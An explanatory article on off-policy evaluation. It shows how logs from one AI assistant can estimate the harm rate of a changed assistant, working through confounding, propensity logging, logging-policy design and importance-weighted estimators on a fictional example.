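# Off-policy evaluation and learning from logged interactions in AI safety

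## What a log can say about a policy that was never run

Off-policy evaluation uses records from one decision-making system to estimate how a different system would have performed in its place. Off-policy learning uses the same kind of records to choose or train the different system. Both grew out of statistics and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from the consequences of its actions. Web companies use them to compare ways of picking advertisements and recommendations before trying a new method on the public. In AI safety, a developer usually wants to use a large record of conversations with one assistant to estimate how much harm a changed assistant would do.

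### Terms and notation

For each request an assistant handles, the log contains a record of the context, the action and the outcome. The context x is what the assistant could see when it acted, such as the request and the conversation so far. The action a is what it did. The outcome y is the recorded result, here 1 if harm followed and 0 if not.

A policy is a rule, possibly random, that gives the probability π(a | x) of each action a in each context x. A language model is a policy because it gives a probability to every possible text for any prompt, but two actions, answer and decline, are enough to begin with. The logging policy, π₀, is the one that was running when the records were collected. The target policy, π, is the one we want to evaluate or improve, and it produced none of the data. The propensity of a logged action is π₀(a | x), the probability with which the logging policy chose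 it.

A policy's value is the average outcome if it handled the whole population of requests:

V(π) = Σₓ p(x) Σₐ π(a | x) μ(x, a)

Here p(x) is the share of requests with context x, μ(x, a) is the average outcome of action a in that context, and Σ means "add up over". The formula takes the average harm for each kind of request, given what the policy would do with it, then averages over the kinds of request according to how common they are. Lower values are better because the outcome is harm, whereas most of the literature uses a reward, such as a click, for which higher is better.

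### The running example

Suppose an assistant receives 100,000 requests, of which 80% are ordinary and 20% are risky, and the log records each request's type. The logging policy answers 95% of the ordinary requests and 20% of the risky ones. Answering causes harm in 0.1% of ordinary cases and 5% of risky ones, and declining never causes harm. In this fictional example, the counts match these rates exactly.

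| Request type | Requests | Answered under the logging policy | Harms in the log | Harm rate when answered | Harms under a policy that answers everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80,000 | 76,000 | 76 | 0.1% | 80 |
| Risky | 20,000 | 4,000 | 200 | 5% | 1,000 |
| All | 100,000 | 80,000 | 276 | 0.345% | 1,080 |

The logging policy caused 276 harms in 100,000 requests, so V(π₀) is 0.276%. This on-policy estimate needs no special method because the policy being evaluated produced the data. Off-policy evaluation estimates what would have happened under a different policy, called the target policy. The target policy here is the simplest one, which answers every request. Its true value is 1,080 harms in 100,000 requests, or 1.08%.

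Evaluation estimates the value of one such policy, which is held fixed, while learning searches a family of policies for the one with the highest value. *DOLCE* (2025) defines the two tasks this way. The search adds a risk. *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data* (Strehl, Langford and Kakade, 2010) describes a log in which one action occurs a million times and another only a hundred. A model fitted to this log will predict outcomes well for the common action and badly for the rare one, and the new policy may choose the rare action because of that bad prediction. Learning also needs an outcome that measures more than harm, because if only harm counted, the best policy in the example would decline every request.

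### Why not simply run the new policy?

The direct way to measure a policy's value is to try it on a random share of users and compare the results. Such trials have drawbacks even when the stakes are only commercial, as *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) describes for the system that places advertisements on the Bing search engine. Engineers must build the change in full, each trial typically takes a couple of months, and the traffic available for experiments is limited.

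A worse drawback in safety work is that the trial causes the harm it is meant to measure. In the example, running the answer-everything policy on all 100,000 requests would cause 804 more harms than the logging policy did. A smaller trial would cause fewer, but estimating the rate of a rare event takes many requests. At a harm rate of 1.08%, estimating the rate to within 10% of its true value with 95% confidence would take about 36,000 requests and cause nearly 400 harms. Reusing the existing log causes no additional harm.

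Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh motivate *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* by noting that executing a bad policy can be costly or dangerous. Mandyam, Limaye and colleagues (2025) raise the same concern about medicine in *APRIL*, where the actions are treatments. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026) raise it in *OTROPE* about language models, which they describe as costly, risky and difficult to evaluate safely online.

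### Why the average in the log misleads

The new policy answers every request, and its true harm rate is more than three times the rate among the answered requests in the log. Of those 80,000 requests, 276 led to harm, so using the log's rate as an estimate for the new policy would give only 0.345%.

Nothing is wrong with the records. The trouble is in the mix of requests behind them. The logging policy declined most of the risky requests, so only 5% of the answered requests are risky, against 20% of all requests:

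- answered requests in the log: 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 5% = 0.345%
- all requests, every one answered: 0.80 × 0.1% + 0.20 × 5% = 1.08%

The harm rates are the same in both lines and only the shares differ. This is confounding, because the type of request influenced both the action and the outcome. It makes answering look safer in the log than answering every request would be. More data will not help, since a log of a hundred million requests would give 0.345% again, with a narrower confidence interval. The better the logging policy was at screening out risky requests, the more the naive figure understates the harm rate of answering everything. If that policy had answered only 5% of risky requests, the log would show 126 harms in 77,000 answers, about 0.16%, while the true rate for answering everything would still be 1.08%.

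Bottou and colleagues illustrate the effect with a medical case that Charig and colleagues published in 1986. Of 350 kidney-stone patients who had open surgery, 78% recovered, compared with 83% of 350 who had a less invasive procedure. Yet open surgery did better on both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). Doctors had mostly given the less invasive procedure to patients with small stones, the milder condition. Applying each treatment's two success rates to all 700 patients, about half of whom had small stones, reverses the overall figures, to 83% for open surgery and 78% for the less invasive procedure.

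In both cases the error can be corrected because the log records the confounder. One can calculate the harm rate for each type of request from the log and combine the rates in the right proportions. Equivalently, one can give each answered request more weight the less likely the logging policy was to answer it.

### Three conditions for recovering the right number

The repair is valid only under certain conditions, which need some notation to state. Capital X, A and Y stand for the context, action and outcome of a record picked at random. Y(a) is the outcome a request would have if the policy took action a, whether or not it did. Every request has a Y(answer) and a Y(decline), but the log shows only one of them. For this reason, *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies* (Rosenbaum and Rubin, 1983) describes estimating causal effects as, in a sense, a missing data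 problem.

Consistency requires the logged outcome to be the outcome of the action actually taken, Y = Y(A). Suppose the assistant declines a risky request, the person gets the instructions from another user whom the assistant did answer, and harm follows. The log then records the harm as an outcome of the refusal. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) gives a commercial example, a social platform where what one user sees affects what another does. Consistency also requires "answer" to mean the same thing under both policies. If the new assistant answers risky requests in more usable detail than the old one did, the 5% harm rate in the log describes only the old assistant's answers.

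There must be no hidden confounder. In symbols, Y(a) ⟂ A | X for every action a, where ⟂ means "is independent of". Among requests with the same recorded context, those the logging policy answered must be as dangerous to answer as those it declined. The condition fails if the old assistant could see a warning on a user's account that the log did not keep. Users' choices can also break it. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) deals with language-model logs in which facts about the users influence both which model they pick and how they judge its output. Douglas and colleagues point out that the condition holds by construction when the logging policy draws actions at random, with probabilities that depend only on the recorded context.

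The last condition is overlap, which means the logging policy must have had some chance of taking any action the target policy might take. Formally, π₀(a | x) > 0 wherever π(a | x) > 0. If the logging policy had declined every risky request, the log would contain 76 harms, all from ordinary requests, and no evidence about answering risky ones. An estimate that ignored this gap would put the answer-everything policy's harm rate at 0.08% instead of 1.08%. Strehl and colleagues prove that their estimator, which caps the weight of any one record, never overstates a policy's value on average if the propensities are right, but may badly understate it where the log has few examples of what the policy would do. An underestimate is cautious when the outcome is clicks, but it makes a dangerous policy look safe when the outcome is harm.

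Together the conditions let recorded averages stand in for the unknown ones. With E for "average of":

μ(x, a) = E[Y(a) | X = x] = E[Y(a) | X = x, A = a] = E[Y | X = x, A = a]

The first equality is the definition of μ. The second holds because, without a hidden confounder, the requests that received action a are representative of all requests with that context. The third follows from consistency, and overlap ensures that there are records to average. The final expression uses only logged data. For risky requests, it equals 200 / 4,000, or 5%. Putting the rates into the formula for V(π) gives 1.08%.

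These conditions carry different levels of risk in practice. An analyst who has the propensities can check overlap directly. The other two conditions cannot be established from the records alone, because they require knowledge of how the system worked.

The formula also assumes that the population of requests stays the same, but people react to a new policy. Bottou and colleagues call a related premise the isolation assumption, meaning that the outcome of one trial does not affect the others. They regard it as true only up to a point and recommend measuring other quantities that would reveal a failure. In advertising, it fails slowly as users who see too many irrelevant ads learn to ignore them. For an assistant, the obvious failure is that users tell others what it will answer. If risky requests rose from 20% to 30% of the total once people learned that the assistant answers everything,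 the harm rate would be 1.57%, but a correct analysis of the old log would still give 1.08%.

### Where the idea comes from

Survey statisticians solved the simplest version of the problem first. When a survey deliberately samples some people more often than others, a plain average of the replies misrepresents the population. In 1952 Horvitz and Thompson published a general technique for samples with unequal selection probabilities, which gives each unit a weight inversely proportional to its chance of inclusion. In *Survey Sampling During the Last 50 Years*, de Waal and Scholtus (2023) explain that this technique and a similar 1943 result by Hansen and Hurwitz mattered because they showed that an estimate can be unbiased even when the chances differ, provided that every chance is known and none is zero. A log of answered requests is a sample of this kind, drawn by the logging policy.

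A survey statistician sets the selection probabilities, but a doctor deciding who gets which treatment doesn't record any. Rosenbaum and Rubin extended the reasoning to such data in 1983 with the propensity score, the probability of treatment given everything recorded about the patient beforehand. They proved that adjusting for this score alone removes the bias due to the recorded characteristics, though unrecorded ones can still cause bias. The propensity must be strictly between 0 and 1, which corresponds to the survey requirement of non-zero selection probabilities.

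Reinforcement learning researchers came to the same idea from a different problem. An agent can follow only one policy at a time, and they wanted it to learn about many from a single stream of experience. In *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000) treated this as a mismatch between two distributions, the one that produced the data and the one of interest. They corrected it with importance sampling, which weights each observation by the ratio of its probabilities under the two. They called the policy that produced the data the behavior policy, a name still common for the logging policy. They also required it to be "soft", the strongest form of overlap, in which every action has some chance of being taken in every state.

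Advertising logs then provided large datasets, but they posed a new difficulty because the systems that produced them often chose ads without deliberate randomness. Strehl and colleagues estimated the missing propensities from the log itself. If a system always shows one ad on Monday and another on Tuesday, and the days are otherwise alike, the two-day log looks as if the system had chosen between the ads by tossing a coin.

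With language models, the actions are texts and the propensities are again often unknown. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) assumes the logged runs came from an unknown mixture of model configurations and trains a simulator to generate the runs a new agent would have produced. Xiang and colleagues start from a limited set of human labels on an older model's responses and match those responses by meaning to unlabelled responses from a newer model. They can then estimate the newer model's performance without knowing the probability either model assigned to any text.

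## Keeping a log that can be reused

When propensities are missing from a log, it is often because nobody saved the probabilities that the system computed as it generated the text. Much else that an analyst later needs is lost in the same way. A developer who expects to reuse a log has to decide, before the system runs, what to record and how much randomness to build into the system's choices.

### What each record must hold

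| What to store | Why |
|---|---|
| Everything the policy saw: the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the conversation, memory from earlier sessions, retrieved documents, tool results, account warnings | Anything missing could be a hidden confounder |
| Versions of the model, filters and system prompt | Without them, records from several policies look like records from one |
| Sampling settings, such as temperature (how random the output is) and cutoffs for unlikely words | They change the probability of every text, and a cutoff makes some texts impossible |
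| The action in full, plus any draft that a filter blocked or changed | The outcome follows from what the user received |
| The propensity at the moment of choice | Weighted estimates divide by it |
| The outcome, its date, and the version of the grader (the person or model that labelled it) | A new grader can look like a change in harm |
| Whether anyone reviewed the case, and its chance of being picked | Otherwise "no harm found" and "nobody looked" are indistinguishable |

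*Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (2016) introduced the Decision Service, a general system built by Microsoft researchers that chooses actions, such as which article to recommend, and learns from the results. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) lists four common failures in such applications: biased partial feedback, incorrect data collection, changing environments and weak monitoring. The Decision Service guards against incorrect data collection by saving the context, the action and the probabilities together when it makes the choice.

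*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) describes two ways logs go wrong. Some systems store a reference to a database entry instead of the entry itself, and the entry later changes. An assistant's log has this flaw if it keeps only the address of a web page the model read. Other systems lose outcomes or attach them to the wrong decision. If half the harm reports in the running example were lost, the estimate for answering everything would fall from 1.08% to 0.54%, though the log would look normal.

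Safety rules that override the policy cause a less obvious error. Foobot, a company that applies reinforcement learning to heating and ventilation, describes a case on its engineering blog. After its policy switches equipment on, a separate rule keeps the equipment on, so the log can pair a high probability of "off" with the results of "on". An assistant with an output filter has the same problem, so the propensity has to describe the whole system, including the filter. Suppose the model drafts an answer to half of the risky requests and the filter blocks 60% of those drafts, regardless of how dangerous they are. Users then get answers to 20% of risky requests, as in the running example. An analyst who uses the model's 50% as the propensity will count each answered risky request twice instead of five times, and will estimate a harm rate of 0.48%.

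### Why rebuilt propensities are worse

An analyst without recorded propensities can estimate them from how often the system took each action, but this can give badly wrong results if the system changed during the logging period. Suppose the developer made the assistant stricter halfway through because risky requests were becoming more dangerous. The assistant received 10,000 risky requests in each half. It answered 35% of them in the first half and 5% in the second, while the harm rate for answering rose from 3% to 7%. The log would contain 105 harms from the first half and 35 from the second.

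Overall, the assistant answered 20% of risky requests, so an analyst who knew only that figure would multiply the 140 harms by five and get 700. The correct number for answering all of them is 1,000, which we get by dividing the harms by the recorded propensities, as in 105 / 0.35 + 35 / 0.05 = 1,000. An analyst who knew the date of the change could also get 1,000, but the recorded propensities give the answer without it.

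The other way to rebuild propensities is to rerun the old system on the logged contexts. This requires the same model, filters, prompt and settings, some of which the developer may have retired. Even identical model weights can give slightly different probabilities on different hardware or software because of rounding. These small errors build up because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the word fragments a model generates one at a time. A consistent error of 0.1% per token changes the probability of a 1,000-token answer by a factor of 2.7.

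An analyst can still estimate propensities when the log records the true ones. Using the estimates sometimes reduces random error, and the analyst can check them against the true values.

### How much to randomise

A deterministic policy always does the same thing in the same context, so its log has no overlap with a policy that would do something else. Randomizing a small share of decisions provides the overlap but causes some harm. In the running example, suppose the assistant keeps answering 95% of ordinary requests, and the developer chooses what share of the 20,000 risky ones it answers at random. An analyst then estimates the harm rate of answering everything by dividing each recorded harm by its propensity. The last column gives the standard error of this estimate, which is the typical size of its random error.

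| Risky requests answered | Expected harms from them | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | No valid estimate |
| 1% | 10 | 0.32 |
| 5% | 50 | 0.14 |
| 20% | 200 | 0.07 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 0.03 |

Quadrupling the share of randomised interactions quadruples the harm but only halves the error. The error depends on the number of harms observed, and an estimate to within 10% still takes about 400 of them, as in a live trial. Collecting a new randomised log therefore causes at least as much harm as testing the new policy directly. Reusing the log can reduce the total harm, because one log can help evaluate many target policies that would otherwise each need a trial.

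### Designing the logging policy

Douglas and colleagues work out which logging policy gives the most accurate estimate from a fixed number of records. They measure accuracy by mean squared error, which is the variance of the estimate plus the square of its bias. If there is overlap, the bias is zero, and the part of the variance that the designer can change is proportional to:

Σₓ p(x) Σₐ π(a | x)² μ(x, a) / π₀(a | x)

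A term is large when the logging policy rarely takes an action that the target policy often takes or that often produces the outcome. The paper calls the resulting tension the reward–coverage tradeoff. In its example, one recommendation succeeds 90% of the time and another 10%. If the target policy shows the better one 90% of the time, the best logging policy shows it about 96% of the time. If the target policy shows it only 10% of the time, the best logging policy shows it 25% of the time, a compromise between how often it succeeds and how often the target policy shows it.

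The best design depends on what the designer knows in advance:

| Known in advance | Best logging policy |
|---|---|
| Neither the target policy nor the outcome rates | Every action equally likely |
| Outcome rates only | Probability μ / (c + μ²), with c set so that the probabilities add up to 1 |
| Target policy only | The target policy itself |
| Both | Probability proportional to π√μ |
| Outcome rates and a range of possible targets | Probability proportional to √(average of π²) × √μ |

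The first three rows minimise the worst-case error. The fourth minimises the error itself, and comes from minimising the sum above with the probabilities in each context adding up to 1. At the minimum, moving a little probability from one action to another doesn't change the sum to first order, so π²μ / π₀² must be the same for all actions. This makes π₀ proportional to π√μ.

The last row suits a developer with several candidate models. Suppose two candidates are equally likely to be the target, and one would always take a certain action while the other never would. That action gets a factor of √0.5, or about 0.71. An action that both candidates take half the time gets a factor of only 0.5, although the average probability is 0.5 in both cases. The design therefore collects more data on actions where the candidates differ.

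These results need care when the outcome is harm. Douglas and colleagues consider outcomes such as a user playing a recommended song, where favouring actions with a high μ is good for users. They prove that the best logging policy for a known target earns at least as much reward as the target itself. When the outcome is harm, this means that the logging policy causes at least as much harm as the target. For example, if the target policy answers half of the risky requests, the formula would have the assistant answer all of them, because declining never causes harm and so has a √μ of zero. That would cause 1,000 harms, against 500 under the target policy. A safety team should first set a limit on expected harm, then choose the random share within it. In this example, a limit of 50 harms allows a share of 5%.

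Outcome rates are usually estimates, and designing a log around inaccurate ones can make it worse than a log collected by running the target policy. Douglas and colleagues recommend moving each action's estimated rate a fraction ε² / (ε² + σ²) of the way towards the average for its context. Here ε² is the variance of the estimation error and σ² is the variance of the true rates across actions. If the estimates are mostly noise, the fraction is close to 1 and the estimates have little effect on the design.

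Good design matters most when there are many possible actions. In one of the paper's simulations, with 10,000 actions, 1,000 records from a policy that focused on promising actions gave as accurate an estimate as 100,000 records from uniform randomisation. Some of the paper's best simple designs never take unpromising actions. This reduces variance but adds some bias, which does not shrink as the log grows. When the outcome is harm, the bias also makes the target policy look safer than it is.

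The paper also gives a threshold for including an action, which is sure to reduce the error if π₀ > 1 / (μ(n p(x) + 1)), where n is the number of records. In the running example, the threshold for answering risky requests is about 0.1%, which corresponds to 20 answers and one expected harm. An estimate from so few answers would have a standard error of about one percentage point. If the assistant answered none, the estimate would be too low by about the same amount.

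### What an AI product can randomise

The model version is a good choice to randomize. If a developer randomly sends 90% of conversations to one version and 10% to another, the propensities are exactly 0.9 and 0.1, with no need to calculate the probability of any text. Both versions should first pass the same safety tests. Developers can also randomize whether an assistant gives a short refusal, an explanation or a safer alternative, then use the log to see which leads people to rephrase the request until they get what they want. Choosing cases for review at random is safer still because it doesn't change what any user receives, though it takes reviewers' time and reduces privacy somewhat.

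Some choices should not be randomized, because one bad draw could do more harm than any estimate could justify. They include whether to give practical help with weapons, whether to direct someone in a suicidal crisis to support, and whether an agent needs approval before an irreversible step. In such cases, a developer can still have the model draft a response and send it to a grader instead of the user. This measures how dangerous the text is, but not what would have happened if someone had received it.

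The draw should also be the same each time a user repeats a request. If an assistant answers 5% of risky requests and makes a new draw each time, a user who tries 14 times has a better than even chance of getting an answer.

### Learning without randomisation

Many commercial systems randomise nothing. Strehl and colleagues treated changes in a system over time as a substitute for randomisation, but that fails if the system rarely changes. *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging* (Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler, 2017) tested whether learning was still possible in machine translation, where companies typically showed users only the most probable translation.

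A system trained to raise the probability of each logged translation in proportion to its reward can maximize this objective by making every logged translation certain, including the bad ones. Lawrence and colleagues divided the objective by the average probability of the logged translations, so that raising one lowered the others' share. A system could still score well by learning only the best-rated examples, so they added a model that predicted the reward of translations absent from the log.

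On German-to-English translations of TED talks, the combined method raised the score from 22.76 to 24.78 BLEU, a measure of similarity to human translations. Training on the human translations themselves gave 25.58. A randomised log gave almost the same improvement as the deterministic one. On news translated from French, training on the deterministic log raised the score by 1.13 points.

The authors' explanation is that the same phrase appears in different sentences and gets different translations, which amounts to a kind of exploration even when the policy is fixed. An assistant that declines every request of a certain kind doesn't get this variation, because its log contains no answers to learn from. The feedback was also simulated from reference translations. For evaluation rather than learning, the authors still used a randomised log of 10,000 sentences. On the TED data, their three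 estimators were too high by 4 to 8 points on average, more than the whole improvement from learning.

### Who is missing from the log

Logs can be missing records because users opt out of data collection or delete their conversations, or because developers delete old records. Propensities can't correct for this, because they describe how the system chose its action, not whether the record was kept. Suppose users delete half of the risky conversations in the running example and none of the ordinary ones. The log then has 80,000 ordinary requests and 10,000 risky ones, and a correct analysis gives a harm rate of 0.64% for answering everything, instead of 1.08%.

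A developer can guard against this by keeping anonymous daily counts of all requests by type, where privacy law and the developer's promises to users allow it. The analyst can then restore the 80:20 mix and get 1.08% again, provided the deleted risky requests were as dangerous as the remaining ones. This assumption is doubtful if people delete conversations because something went wrong. Short retention also hides harms that take time to appear. If a harm comes to light after eight months and the developer deletes records after six, the developer can't connect the harm to the original interaction.

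### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will require logs for high-risk systems. These include AI for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. A general-purpose assistant is not high-risk merely because it answers questions.

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). The records must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring after the system goes on sale. Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). The same minimum applies to deployers, the organisations that use the systems, and they must also monitor how the systems operate (European Commission,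 *Article 26*). Other applicable law, particularly on data protection, can override both retention periods.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, has them start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, attributes the postponement partly to late technical standards, most of which are still in development. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

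The three articles do not require anyone to record the probability of an action, so a company could comply with all of them and still have a log that is useless for off-policy evaluation.

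## Estimating a new policy's value from single decisions

The simplest methods treat every record as a separate decision whose outcome depends only on its own context and action, a setting called a contextual bandit. This assumption suits an assistant that answers or declines single requests, but not a long conversation, where an early reply changes what the user asks next.

Most of the methods use importance weights. The weight of record i is the target policy's probability of the logged action divided by the propensity:

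wᵢ = π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ | xᵢ)

In the running example, the target policy answers every request, so an answered ordinary request has a weight of 1/0.95, or about 1.05, and an answered risky one has a weight of 1/0.2, or 5. Declined requests have a weight of zero because the target policy never declines.

### Inverse propensity scoring

Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) averages the weighted outcomes over all n records:

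V̂_IPS = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ yᵢ

For the running example this is (76/0.95 + 200/0.2) / 100,000 = 1.08%, the true value.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many possible logs equals the true value. To see why, take one context x. The logging policy chooses action a with probability π₀(a | x), and the average outcome is then μ(x, a), so the weighted outcome has the average

E[wy | x] = Σₐ π₀(a | x) × [π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)] × μ(x, a) = Σₐ π(a | x) μ(x, a)

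The propensities cancel, leaving the target policy's average outcome in that context. Averaging over contexts gives V(π). An action the logging policy never takes drops out of the first sum, so without overlap the estimate omits any harm such actions would cause.

An unweighted average of only the records where the two policies agree, which gave 0.345% in the running example, can rank two policies in the wrong order. The online teaching notebook *Off-Policy Evaluation* simulates a rule for treating customer accounts that was worth 61.9 per account, slightly less than the logging policy's 62.8, but the unweighted average estimated the rule's value at 64.0.

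The variance of the IPS estimate is (E[w²y²] − V(π)²) / n, which gives the running example a standard error of 0.071 percentage points. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings* (Saito and Joachims, 2022) splits this variance into three parts. In the example, about 95% comes from randomness in whether an answer leads to harm, about 4% from randomness in which requests the policy answered, and the remaining 1% from the mix of requests that arrived. Better weighting or modelling can reduce the 4%, but the 95% shrinks only with more data or a cap on the weights, and a cap introduces bias.

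### Self-normalised weights

The weights average 1 in expectation, as the derivation above shows if every y is 1. In any particular log they average slightly more or less. Self-normalised IPS corrects for this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records:

V̂_SN = Σᵢ wᵢ yᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

The weights in the running example add up to exactly 100,000, so the estimate is again 1.08%.

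In *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, Swaminathan and Joachims describe two anomalies of plain IPS that self-normalisation removes. First, plain IPS can give impossible values. In a log of ten requests, three harmful answers with a weight of 5 each would produce a harm rate of 150%. Second, its result depends on how the analyst codes the outcome. Suppose the old assistant happened to answer 4,060 risky requests instead of the expected 4,000, and 203 of the answers led to harm. Plain IPS then gives a harm rate of 1.095%. If the analyst instead records safe outcomes as 1 and harmful ones as 0, it gives a safety rate of 99.205%, which implies a harm rate of 0.795%. The self-normalised estimate is 1.092% with either coding.

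An analyst who uses plain IPS should therefore code the rare event as 1. If safe outcomes were coded as 1 instead, the standard error in the running example would be 0.29 points, four times as large, because every fluctuation in the weights would affect the estimate.

Self-normalising introduces a small bias, since the average of a ratio is not the ratio of the averages. Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, show that this bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n, faster than the standard error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. In the running example, the bias is about 0.00003 points.

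Jeunen and Gupta also prove that a different correction is at least as accurate in large samples. It subtracts a fixed baseline β from every outcome before weighting and adds it back afterwards:

V̂_β = β + (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ (yᵢ − β)

In large samples, self-normalising is equivalent to using the policy's true value as the baseline. The best baseline is Cov(w, wy) / Var(w), which is 4.8% in the running example, whereas self-normalising corresponds to 1.08%. The best baseline barely reduces the standard error there, from 0.071 points with either plain IPS or self-normalising to 0.070. The gain grows when the two policies differ more and the outcome is less rare. For very small logs, Jeunen and Gupta still consider self-normalising a stable and convenient default.

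### Clipped and smoothed weights

If the old policy took an action once in a thousand times, one harmful record can add as much to the estimate as a thousand ordinary ones. Clipping limits this by capping every weight at some number M:

V̂_M = (1/n) Σᵢ min(wᵢ, M) yᵢ

With M = 3, each answered risky request in the running example counts three times instead of five, and the estimate falls to (76/0.95 + 200 × 3) / 100,000 = 0.68%. The standard error also falls, from 0.071 to 0.043 percentage points, but the estimate is 0.40 points too low, and a longer log won't remove this bias.

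Clipping at 3 would reduce the mean squared error only if the log had fewer than about 2,000 requests. At that size, the standard error without clipping is half a percentage point, so neither estimate would be very useful. The bias from clipping also makes the new policy look safer than it is, as with the capped estimator of Strehl and colleagues.

A fixed cap is therefore a poor choice for a growing log. Metelli, Russo and Restelli compare several schemes in *Minimax off-policy evaluation and learning with subgaussian and differentiable importance weighting* and give a cap that grows with √n. For the running example at 95% confidence, this cap is around 250, ignoring constant factors, so it would not clip any weights.

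They also propose a smooth alternative to the cap. Its simplest version replaces w with w / (1 − λ + λw), which leaves a weight of 1 unchanged and never exceeds 1/λ. With λ = 0.1, a weight of 5 becomes about 3.6 and the estimate in the example becomes 0.79%. In a synthetic test with 1,000 samples, heavy-tailed weights and a quantity that ranged from −100 to 100, their method had an average error of 2.1, against 4.2 for clipping and 5.8 for plain weights. On decision problems built from 11 classification datasets, it did about as well as self-normalising.

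Another scheme in their comparison, optimistic shrinkage, uses τw / (w² + τ). The adjusted weight falls towards zero as w rises above √τ. Used alone, this scheme would give almost no influence to the answers the old assistant gave most rarely, which may be the most dangerous ones.

### Predicting outcomes with a model

The direct method uses no weights. The analyst fits a model μ̂(x, a) that predicts the outcome of each action in each context, then averages its predictions for what the target policy would do:

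V̂_DM = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ π(a | xᵢ) μ̂(xᵢ, a)

The first correction for the misleading average was to calculate a harm rate for each type of request and combine the rates in the right proportions. This is a direct method with a very simple model. It works in the running example because there are only two types of request. Real requests vary in many ways, so the model has to generalise.

Suppose the model correctly predicts 0.1% harm for answered ordinary requests but predicts 2% for answered risky ones, where the true rate is 5%. This error is plausible because 95% of the answers in the log went to ordinary requests, so a model that predicts similar harm rates for both types will still fit most of the log well. The estimate is then 0.80 × 0.1% + 0.20 × 2% = 0.48%, less than half the true overall rate.

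The standard error does not reflect this problem. With the model held fixed, the standard error is only 0.002 points, because the predictions don't vary with the outcomes in the log. In *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015) attribute the problem to the usual practice of fitting the model without regard to the target policy, which can leave the model inaccurate for the actions that policy will choose.

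### The doubly robust estimator

The doubly robust estimator starts from the model's predictions and uses the weighted records to correct them:

V̂_DR = V̂_DM + (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ (yᵢ − μ̂(xᵢ, aᵢ))

In the running example, the model predicts 80 harms among the 4,000 answered risky requests, but the log contains 200. Each of the 120 harms that the model did not predict has a weight of 5, so the correction is 600 / 100,000, or 0.60 percentage points. The predictions for ordinary requests were right, so they need no correction. The corrected estimate is 0.48% + 0.60% = 1.08%.

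The name refers to a guarantee that the estimate converges to the truth if either the model or the propensities are correct. To prove it, let π̂₀ be the propensity that the analyst uses, which may differ from the true π₀. In a given context, the average of one term of the estimate is

Σₐ π μ̂ + Σₐ π₀ (π / π̂₀)(μ − μ̂) = Σₐ π μ + Σₐ π (μ̂ − μ)(1 − π₀ / π̂₀)

The first sum on the right is the value we want, and the second is the bias. Each term of the bias is the model's error times the relative error of the propensity, so it is zero if either error is zero.

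The table applies this to the running example. The wrong propensity is the 50% that an analyst would use after overlooking the output filter.

| Model for answered risky requests | Estimate with the correct propensity, 20% | Estimate with the wrong propensity, 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain IPS) | 1.08% | 0.48% |
| Correct, 5% | 1.08% | 1.08% |
| Wrong, 2% | 1.08% | 0.72% |

When the propensities and the model are both somewhat wrong, the estimate is often still better than either method alone, but this isn't guaranteed. If the analyst underestimated the propensity as 5%, each risky answer would have a weight of 20. Combined with the wrong model, this would give an estimate of 2.88%, much further from the truth than the model's own 0.48%. Overlap still matters, because where π₀ is zero, the last factor in the bias is 1 and the estimate keeps the model's full error.

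The proof assumes the model was fixed before the analyst looked at the records used to correct it. A model fitted to the same records will partly reproduce their random errors, which makes the remaining errors look too small. The usual remedy is cross-fitting, in which the analyst splits the log into parts and uses the records in each part to correct a model fitted to the other parts.

Dudík and colleagues tested the three approaches on nine classification datasets, hiding the outcome of every action except one chosen at random. They repeated this 500 times for each dataset. The direct method had a large bias because a linear model could not capture the errors it had to predict. IPS and the doubly robust estimator were unbiased because the propensities were exact, and the doubly robust estimator varied less.

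That gain in precision depends on the kind of outcome. In Dudík and colleagues' variance formula, a good model reduces the variance that comes from the old policy's random choice of actions, but not the variance that comes from randomness in the outcomes. For rare harms, most of the variance comes from the outcomes. Even a perfect model would lower the standard error in the running example only from 0.071 to 0.070 points, so the main reason to use the doubly robust estimator there is that it protects against mistakes.

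### When there are thousands of actions

A support assistant might choose among thousands of prepared replies instead of between answering and declining. The logging policy then uses most replies rarely or never, and the weights become very large. In simulations by Saito and Joachims, raising the number of actions from 10 to 5,000 with the same number of records increased the mean squared error of IPS more than 300-fold. A doubly robust estimator also became much less accurate.

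Saito and Joachims' solution is to weight features of the actions, such as a reply's topic or how much practical detail it gives. If e is the feature of the logged action, the weight becomes

w(x, e) = p(e | x, π) / p(e | x, π₀)

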